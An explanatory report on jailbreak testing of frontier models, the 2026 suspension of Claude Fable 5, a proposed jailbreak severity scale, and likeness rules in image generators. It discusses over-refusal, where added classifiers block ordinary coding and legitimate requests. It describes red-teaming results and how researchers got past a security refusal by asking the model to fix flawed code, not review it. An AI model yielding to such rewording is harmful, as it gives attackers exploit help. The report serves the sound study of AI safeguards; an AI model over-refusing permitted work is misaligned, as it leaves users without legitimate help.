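GPT-5.5, the model behind those guardrails, completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defences, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

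#### Finding and repairing jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

OpenAI first ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 processor-hours, or about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 chip. It then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0 per cent of tasks. OpenAI used the finding to improve its guardrails, and the success rate for that attack fell to zero.

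The fall from 83.0 to 10.0 per cent shows how much the filters outside the model were already contributing. The zero is a narrower result because it measures only one attack, which OpenAI had studied and defended against, and a new attack could still succeed.

In every round of testing up to the model's launch, AISI's red team found new universal jailbreaks for security requests, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak that AISI reported. AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

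Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. OpenAI says it fixed everything they found before launch. Yet AISI was still getting past the guardrails in its own tests, so fixing every known jailbreak did not mean that few remained.

AISI and the private firms had advantages over a real attacker. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. AISI also had the exact wording of the policy. An outsider would probably need more than a few hours to find the same jailbreaks, but outsiders are far more numerous and have no deadline.

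Security may have been the weak point partly because OpenAI's monitoring system missed more of the high-risk cases there than in biology. In OpenAI's tests on a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 80.6 per cent of high-risk security cases, compared with 94.8 per cent in biology. AISI needed six hours to defeat the security guardrails on GPT-5.5 and often only hours on GPT-5.6, so its tests show no clear increase in the effort required from one model to the next.

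### OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals with Astra. It said that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in its security jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card also gives refusal rates for other subjects and for two smaller models in the GPT-6 family.

| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
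|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

The share of security jailbreak prompts that worked fell from 41 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra. Chance cannot explain the improvement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that failed is 53.9 to 64.1 per cent for Sol and 88.4 to 94.4 per cent for Astra. Security was still Astra's lowest score of the five subjects, although OpenAI considers the model most dangerous in that subject.

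These scores are for the models without their classifiers, on prompts aimed at earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, but developers generally defend biology best, so the product with its classifiers was much better protected than the model alone. Astra's 91.5 per cent likewise applies to the model alone, not to its guardrails as a whole.

Some of the other scores may partly reflect over-refusal. OpenAI says GPT-6 Luna's improvement may come in part from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

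#### Attacks on the whole system

OpenAI also attacked Astra with the model's filters in place. It first tried jailbreaks from earlier testing and found that protection against them had not materially weakened. Previously reported security jailbreaks, and systematic variations on them, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it has added fixes and is still testing them.

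Four private red-teaming firms tested the same guardrails and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required getting the model to do things the policy is meant to block. OpenAI then measured how much of its skill the model retained. The firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but OpenAI's own team could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal policies.

OpenAI's team found jailbreaks in a system where four experienced firms reported none that qualified, so the firms' result does not show that none existed. The difference may come from access, computing power or the criteria for counting a jailbreak. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them slow and costly to find.

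### Anthropic's classifiers and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published encouraging results for its classifiers since 2025, but they cannot be combined into a single trend because it has measured different things. It reported an attack success rate for the first version and a rate of serious vulnerabilities for the 2026 redesign, which it tested partly through its bounty programme. For Fable 5, it reported whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak.

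The early classifiers could also be broken. Davies says his team worked on them with Anthropic and found, reported and helped fix several attacks. Those results also provide little evidence about security requests, which Anthropic did not yet block in real time.

Fable 5 is the main test of Anthropic's security classifiers. In the weeks before its launch, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its guardrails. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that unlocks a wide range of security capabilities. Narrower jailbreaks existed, including one that led the government to order the model's suspension.

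#### What an unsuccessful search proves

A simple calculation shows how much an unsuccessful search can establish. If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of r per hour, and the rate stays constant, then:

chance of finding none in H hours = e^(−rH)

The testers' "thousands" of hours could mean 3,000. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average to find, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the average is longer than 1,000 hours. It would not rule out an average of 10,000 hours, because the chance of finding none would then be about 74 per cent.

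After launch, many more people can try to find a universal jailbreak. If 5,000 users spent two hours each, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. At an average of one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, the chance that at least one user would succeed is about 63 per cent. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find one.

The calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, which makes the test look more thorough than it was. Several teams may try the same ideas, and some testers are much better than others. Attack techniques also improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies says that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress.

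Even so, the Fable 5 result is considerably better than the results for the systems that AISI defeated in a few hours. If universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 took seven hours to find, testers would almost certainly have found one in thousands of hours. AISI took part in the testing, so at least some of the testers had a strong record. But Anthropic does not say how many of the hours AISI contributed, or whether AISI had the kind of inside view that OpenAI gave it. Without that information, the result cannot show that Anthropic's guardrails are stronger than OpenAI's by any particular amount.

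Fable 5's wide safety margin at launch probably contributed to the result. Besides blocking requests, Anthropic aimed to ensure that any jailbreak would be narrow or take a great deal of effort to find, and to detect misuse quickly enough to stop it. For that purpose, it began requiring that customer data from Fable be kept for 30 days, which it admits does real harm to its relations with customers.

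#### Evidence on the newest models

The test results for Fable 5 and Astra may not apply to their successors, because Anthropic has narrowed Fable's security classifiers twice and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models became less resistant to jailbreaks.

Independent tests have not kept up with these changes. As of late November 2026, AISI's list of publications includes no jailbreak test of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model. The list does include a September study of GPT-6 Astra, but that study examined unauthorised attacks by the model itself in simulations, not attempts by users to get past its guardrails.

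## Which jailbreaks count as serious failures

Anyone with enough time can probably find a jailbreak for any current system, so finding one is weak evidence of danger. How serious a jailbreak is depends much more on what it gets the model to produce. Anthropic distinguishes three cases.

A minor jailbreak gets an answer that is very unlikely to do harm and that the classifiers block only as part of the safety margin, such as the location of a simple bug that many other tools can find. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one behaviour that the provider has good reason to block, such as a working exploit for one type of flaw. Anthropic typically rates these as low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do little else with them. A universal jailbreak is the most serious, because one technique might help an attacker break into a network, move through it and write ransomware.

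An attack success rate can include all three. The difference mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic judged a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to be minor and the US government treated it as a threat to national security.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer guardrails, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

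On Thursday night, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

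The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It was an export control, a legal restriction on giving foreigners access to a technology. It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, who had lost access by about 10 p.m.

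On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that their talks had yielded "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned the next day.

#### What the Amazon researchers did

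The most detailed public description of the research comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years. Anthropic sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

According to Moussouris, the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with flaws planted in it. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. When they asked Fable 5 to fix the code instead, it helped. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

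Anthropic puts the emphasis slightly differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the company was mainly worried about the model's ability to write "proofs of concept".

These accounts could well describe the same output. A tester can check a repair by confirming that an input which triggered the flaw in the old code no longer does so in the new code. An attacker can use the same input as a starting point against machines still without the repair, although building a reliable attack from it may take much more work.

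The jailbreak also exposed a difficulty in the policy. A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so a user who can ask for repairs can learn where the flaws are. A classifier meant to allow repairs but block some searches for flaws has to guess what the user will do with the answer.

### The officials' case

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration until the government's national security systems were secure enough.

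This argument is more about the abilities the guardrails restrict than the particular bugs in Amazon's report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model. If a simple change of wording got past Fable 5's guardrails, an official could reasonably worry about what a more determined user would get, even if the first results were trivial.

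Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports a further complaint, that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for a clearinghouse planned under an executive order on AI security. But that executive order described its oversight as voluntary, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection.

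The Decoder also suggests that the government may have wanted guardrails that nobody could get past. This is the writer's interpretation, as the article quotes no official who demanded it. No developer could meet such a demand today. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof does not show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, or whether the result would be useful.

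Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argues that requiring every developer to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all leading developers from releasing new models. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in the systems it tested, which supports this argument. The argument is weaker against a rule that applies only to models above a certain capability level, which is closer to what the official described to Axios.

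### The case that the jailbreak was minor

Anthropic's main evidence is that weaker models could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. On the day of the order, the company said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing by bypassing Fable 5's guardrails to find them.

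Moussouris goes further and disputes that the researchers bypassed anything. In her view, defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and the requests worked because they were defensive. She argues that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. She compares the order to export controls on "intrusion software" agreed in 2013 under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use technology. Those controls were so broad that they covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she spent years helping to renegotiate them.

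Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. According to CyberScoop, they wrote that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better than any other model. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the research paper, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these tools than of what Amazon found.

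#### How much weight each account deserves

Anthropic had just lost its most capable product and had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor. Moussouris received the paper from Anthropic but said the company was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). Her firm sells help managing vulnerabilities, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells cloud services to governments. It declined to give Axios details of its discussions with officials.

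The closest thing to an independent judgement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a group of testers within the Commerce Department. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the new guardrails and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the guardrails that the order had treated as inadequate. But this account comes from Anthropic, which published it without test results while announcing a settlement with the government.

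The case may also be less borderline than Anthropic says. Its published list of blocked activities makes an exception for vulnerabilities that other models can find, but not for exploits that other models can write. If the demonstration code counts as an exploit, the jailbreak produced something that Anthropic meant to block because of the type of work, even though this example gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic can then defend the label "minor" only on the grounds that the output had little value to attackers.

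In September, Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 search source code for any vulnerability, so users no longer need a jailbreak for that part of what Amazon's researchers did. This is consistent with Anthropic's view of searching for flaws.

### The repair and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that in the remaining cases the information obtained may be too vague to help an attacker.

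The figure covers only one known technique, as does OpenAI's result after its repairs to GPT-5.6. Resilient Cyber says CAISI independently verified the figure, but Anthropic's announcement attributes only the general judgement of strength to CAISI.

The tradeoff was that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many. A classifier is likely to block more ordinary work when the jailbreak it targets closely resembles that work. This jailbreak consisted largely of a request to fix code, which programmers constantly make for innocent reasons, so some increase was almost unavoidable.

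Moussouris had predicted this drawback. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need the stronger model will never qualify for Mythos. She also expects other US developers to make their guardrails more sensitive so that the government does not single them out. Her earlier claim that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour was too strong if the 99 per cent figure is right, but Anthropic's own account supports her prediction of the drawback.

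The security value of the repair depends on how serious the jailbreak was. If other models freely gave the same help, the new classifier interrupted more programmers while withholding almost nothing from attackers. It would still have improved security if the technique could have extracted output more dangerous than what Amazon's researchers obtained. The repair may also have been worthwhile as a way to end the suspension, since users were better off with an overcautious Fable 5 than without it.

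### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
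|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack one technique works on | Works on many | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Works with one prompt, or on the first or second try | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
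| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or very easy to find | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain concerns expertise in security, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. One jailbreak might save an expert hacker weeks of work but require great skill with prompts. Another might be simple to use but help only people who are new to hacking.

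The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of CJS-4, a public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

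An assessor can raise the calculated level but not lower it, so a company cannot calculate an awkwardly high level and then argue it down. Reasons to raise it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that would take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with another. The company could still choose lower scores on the individual axes, since much of the judgement is in assigning those scores.

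The scale needs some discretion because adding up the scores can underrate a dangerous jailbreak. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A public prompt that works instantly on every task, but gives only a little help to beginners, could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that produces an expert-level exploit for one critical flaw, after considerable effort, could score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. If the exploit works against software that millions of organisations use, it could do far more damage than the public prompt, and an assessor would have good reason to raise the technique's level.

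Anthropic said it would start adding preliminary protections against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme for researchers to submit possible security jailbreaks of Fable 5.

#### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. In the example, a user jailbreaks a hypothetical model and gets it to find the flaw. In December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find Log4Shell, the jailbreak would have given the attacker a large capability gain, and its severity would have been high. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain would be zero and the level CJS-0.

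The model does the same thing in both years, but severity falls because the alternatives have improved. Anthropic's blocking policy for vulnerability searches likewise changes with what other models can do. The rule that nobody can lower a score presumably applies only within a single assessment, so an assessor who rates the jailbreak again years later would compare it with the tools available then and could give it a lower score.

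By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would also have a capability gain of zero or close to zero. If the gain were zero, scoring would stop there, and the calculated level would not reflect the technique's most alarming feature, which is that an ordinary request to fix code was enough.

### Whether a jailbreak is harmless if weaker models can do the same

The capability gain axis and Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 both rest on the premise that a jailbreak does little harm if it gives attackers only what they can get elsewhere. This is convincing for a single piece of output. Anyone who wanted the demonstration code in Amazon's report could get it from the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so withholding it from users of Fable 5 would protect nobody.

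Two models that "can" both do something may differ greatly in how reliably they do it. Suppose a weak model finds a certain flaw in 5 runs out of 100 and a strong one in 90. If the runs are independent, an attacker would need about 45 runs of the weak model to have the same chance of finding the flaw as in one run of the strong model (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90), and would have to sort through any false alarms. Anthropic's draft allows for this in principle, because it lowers the capability gain when a technique produces many useless results. Anthropic's announcement about the Amazon report gave no success rates for the models it compared.

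Even if weaker models can match a jailbreak's output in one test, the same jailbreak might produce output they can't match in another. Amazon's researchers used known and planted flaws, and weaker models could find the ones that Fable 5 identified. That comparison couldn't show whether the same request would also make Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Testing that would require using the same wording on code with flaws that are much harder to find, and comparing several models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

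How serious a jailbreak is probably depends on the task it allows. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 outperformed Opus 5 at building attacks but not at finding flaws. A jailbreak limited to finding bugs in source code may therefore add little, even when the bugs are difficult. One that reliably produced working exploits would be far more serious.

Using rival products as the baseline also creates a problem. If each developer relaxes its guardrails because another model already offers the same help, attackers gain more at every step, although no single release appears to add much. The comparison is fairest when the other model gives its help without a jailbreak and its developer cannot withdraw it. Some scoring systems avoid the issue by judging the output alone. For example, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which describes tests for a programme that pays for jailbreak reports, includes an anthrax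 test that measures how much prohibited material the answer contains, even if that material is available elsewhere. Such a test is steadier over time, but it can give a high score to an answer that helps nobody.

The premise holds reasonably well for Amazon's particular results. Kimi K2.7, a model that could reproduce them, comes from a Chinese developer outside US export controls. The evidence that the technique itself was harmless is less complete, because the public accounts cover only the easy flaws the researchers tried it on.

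### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic's scale would let the companies that sell the models help write the standard for judging the models' failures. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities, and would prefer the standard to come from an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its security guidance. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, which had reached version 0.8. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, and Anthropic is also represented in it.

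The same article draws a lesson from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies used these ratings to set repair deadlines, but the ratings did not account for whether attackers were using a flaw or could reach the affected computer. The government has since replaced CVSS for this purpose. Anthropic's scale similarly leaves out what the model is connected to. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of a model that can change a company's live systems.

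Researchers who report jailbreaks also have little power when a developer disagrees with them. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he and his co-authors say that developers listen but dispute the severity, decide alone when to update their guardrails and do not guarantee that they will act on a finding. A common scale would let both sides describe a disagreement in the same terms, but someone would still have to settle it.

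The government has no published threshold either. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that some models may warrant export restrictions, but that such decisions need a transparent process with clear rules, and he called on Congress to create one. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its new guardrails for independent testing. Anthropic's scale could help officials decide which reports are urgent. As of late November 2026, however, there was no sign of a revised version, or of a government or another developer using the scale to rate a real jailbreak.

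## What image generators restrict about real people

An image generator cannot tell whether a real person has consented to being depicted, much as a security classifier cannot tell whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Someone who uploads a photo of a woman and asks for a new background may be the woman herself, a friend or a stalker, and the photo and request are the same in each case. Providers respond with likeness restrictions, rules that limit images or video of identifiable real people.

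### Four separate rules

Companies use four different rules to restrict images of real people, and a picture that one rule allows may be prohibited under another.

The broadest rule prohibits images of any identifiable real person. Civitai, a website for sharing image models and their output, adopted it in May 2025. *Policy Update* (2025) applies the rule to both private individuals and celebrities, even when the picture is harmless. It also covers fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Moderators only have to decide whether a picture shows a real person and don't have to consider consent or harm.

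A narrower rule prohibits naming public figures. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) bars sellers of AI-generated images on its picture marketplace from using a known person's name in the prompt, title or keywords. Software can find names easily, but checking a prompt for them can miss one that produces a recognizable film star without naming anyone. It can also flag a prompt that includes a famous name but produces a picture that looks like nobody in particular.

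A consent rule allows only depictions that the person shown has agreed to. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". The rule protects private people as much as celebrities. If it applied to every kind of picture, it would rule out most political caricature, because few politicians would give permission.

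A harm rule prohibits certain depictions, mainly sexual, deceptive or defamatory ones, and allows the rest. A user could generate a picture of a prime minister surfing, but not a fake news photo of her arrest. This rule leaves users the most freedom but requires the most judgement, since a picture may become deceptive only once someone adds a caption.

### What the written policies prohibit

The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*. The policy of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now carries the name SpaceXSI.

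| | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in general | No use of a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity"; no defamation | No undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | No deceptive impersonation, defamation or "false light" | No images that could harass, abuse, defame or otherwise harm |
| Public figures | General rule; no political campaigning | General rule | General rule | Also no offensive or inflammatory images; no election images |
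| Private people in photos | General rule | No use of personal data or biometrics without legally required consent | No undressing, and no sexual alteration | No edits that could lead to harassment, abuse or harm |
| Sexual images | No non-consensual intimate content | No non-consensual intimate imagery; no pornography | No pornographic likenesses | No adult content at all |
| Minors | No sexualisation or exploitation | No sexual abuse or exploitation | No sexualisation or exploitation | No sexualisation, in real or generated images |
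| The dead | No specific rule | Impersonation rule covers them | No specific rule | No specific rule |

All four companies rely mainly on the harm rule, and none bans images of named public figures outright. OpenAI also requires consent, but only if the result could pass as authentic, so an obvious cartoon doesn't need it. xAI bans "false light," a legal term for giving a misleading impression of someone. Read broadly, the ban could cover almost any realistic picture of an event that never happened.

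A product's filters can be much stricter than the company's written policy. Google's policy would allow a clearly labelled picture of a film star, but Google tells developers who use its cloud service that its filter for photorealistic celebrities can block either the prompt or the finished image. Google also blocks videos of prominent people unless the developer's project is on an allowlist. A setting in Google's *Vertex AI V1 API* lets developers allow everyone, only adults or no people.

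Google's own descriptions of its rule differ too. A Google help page on enforcement, titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists "using someone's image without their consent" as a privacy violation. The policy itself prohibits using personal data without consent only where the law requires consent. A user who read only the policy could reasonably think that a harmless picture of a neighbour was acceptable.

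### How OpenAI came to allow public figures

OpenAI's earlier image generators, the DALL·E series, had technical measures meant to prevent any image of a public figure. OpenAI dropped this approach on 25 March 2025, when it added image generation to ChatGPT through its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the new system would allow images of adult public figures, under the same limits that applied to edits of uploaded photos. It would still try to block photorealistic images of public figures under 18, as well as sexual and other prohibited content. Public figures could opt out.

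OpenAI justified the change by citing the value of educational, historical, satirical and political images. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, gave further reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She did not want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so the company let people decide for themselves. She also argued that developers overrate hypothetical worst cases and underrate everyday benefits such as humour. She said more precise technical controls had made a more permissive policy possible.

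An opt-out requires the people depicted to know it exists and to request it themselves. On 10 April, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. The scheme is also of little use to private people, because an image model usually can't draw them from their names, so anyone who wants a fake picture of them will upload a photo.

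OpenAI chose the opposite default for its video app, Sora. *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026) describes measures to block public figures unless they had joined a scheme called "characters". Users who joined recorded their own appearance and voice, decided who could use them and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even another user's draft. OpenAI said its rules were tighter for video than for images because Sora's output was more realistic and had motion and sound.

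People who have died cannot join such a scheme. In October 2025, OpenAI blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate, after users had made "disrespectful" ones. *OpenAI Is Prohibiting Sora Users From Generating Videos of Martin Luther King* (Shibu, 2025) reports that King's daughter had posted about the matter on Instagram the week before. An estate can object only once it learns of the videos, and many historical figures have no estate.

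By March 2026, Sora also accepted photos of friends and relatives if the user attested that those people had consented. OpenAI relied on that attestation but applied stricter limits to these videos than to those made with characters. It closed Sora on 26 April, ending the most detailed consent scheme that any of the four companies had described.

People who find their likeness in an image or video made with the Gemini app can complain to Google, which may then restrict the account of whoever made it. They have to be at least 18, sign in with a personal account and pass a selfie check, so minors cannot complain directly. The complaint does not remove the image or video; Google has a separate process for that.

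### From request to finished picture

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to show her accepting an Academy Award. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how the version released in September 2026 screens such a request. A language model first checks whether the request violates policy. A monitoring model then examines the photo and the wording together, because a harmless photo and a harmless phrase can combine into a malicious edit. If neither check blocks the request, the image model makes the picture, and the monitor examines the result before the user sees it.

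A language model may also rewrite the request before an image is generated. In the "thinking" mode that OpenAI added in April 2026, a reasoning model first expands a basic prompt and can search the web. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to turn prohibited requests into safe ones, much as a text model gives a safe completion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) compares results with and without thinking mode on prompts written to produce prohibited images.

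| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Share that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Violating images the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violating images the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violating images at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images that both checks missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

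Thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images, but the checks missed a larger share of them, so almost the same proportion would have reached the user. Presumably the rewriting prevented the obvious cases and left the subtle ones.

In standard mode, the image check missed 12.7 per cent of the prohibited images and the prompt check missed 22.8 per cent. In all, 3.9 per cent got past both checks, somewhat more than the roughly 2.9 per cent (0.127 × 0.228) expected if their misses were independent. The prompt check still caught 60 of the 87 prohibited images that the image check missed.

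These results cover every prohibited subject, including violence and self-harm. OpenAI also reports no separate figure for likeness in its tests of Images 2.5. It groups fabricated or compromising pictures of real people with religious satire and jailbreak attempts in an "other" category.

Extra checks also cause over-refusals. In 2025, OpenAI tested the GPT-4o system on requests collected from red-teamers, first with the filters alone and then with the chat model also able to refuse. Letting the chat model refuse reduced policy violations from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent, but raised over-refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, over-refusals stayed below 1 per cent in both setups.

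#### What the checks can know about identity and consent

A prompt check cannot always determine whether a name refers to a real person. In the forum post *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer describes asking Google's image model for a close-up of "John Smith" with short brown hair and a sharp suit, and receiving the error code for a celebrity. The developer considered the prompt entirely typical, and nothing in it identified a particular John Smith.

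A check on an uploaded photo can recognise some famous faces but not most private people, and recognising someone does not establish whether they consented. Xerost, in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, reports having a signed licence from an artist to make AI videos, but Google's filter rejected the artist's photo before generation began. This is one developer's unverified account, but the result is expected from a filter that recognises faces and has no access to contracts. An allowlist can solve the problem, as verified access does for security work, because a person at the company can read the licence.

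The photo check can also estimate age. OpenAI set its 2025 classifier to treat borderline cases as children and tested it on nearly 4,000 images. It recognised 97 per cent of the photorealistic children but only 77.6 per cent of the photorealistic adults, and a fifth of its "child" labels were wrong. More than half of the photorealistic people in the test were children, so if children are less common in real uploads, a larger share of those labels would be wrong.

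If a request includes neither a name nor a photo, only the check on the finished picture can catch a famous face. That check cannot tell whether an unfamiliar face belongs to a real private person, or predict where the user will publish the picture. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* state that the system may lack the context to produce suitable images for every situation, and ask developers to check suitability themselves.

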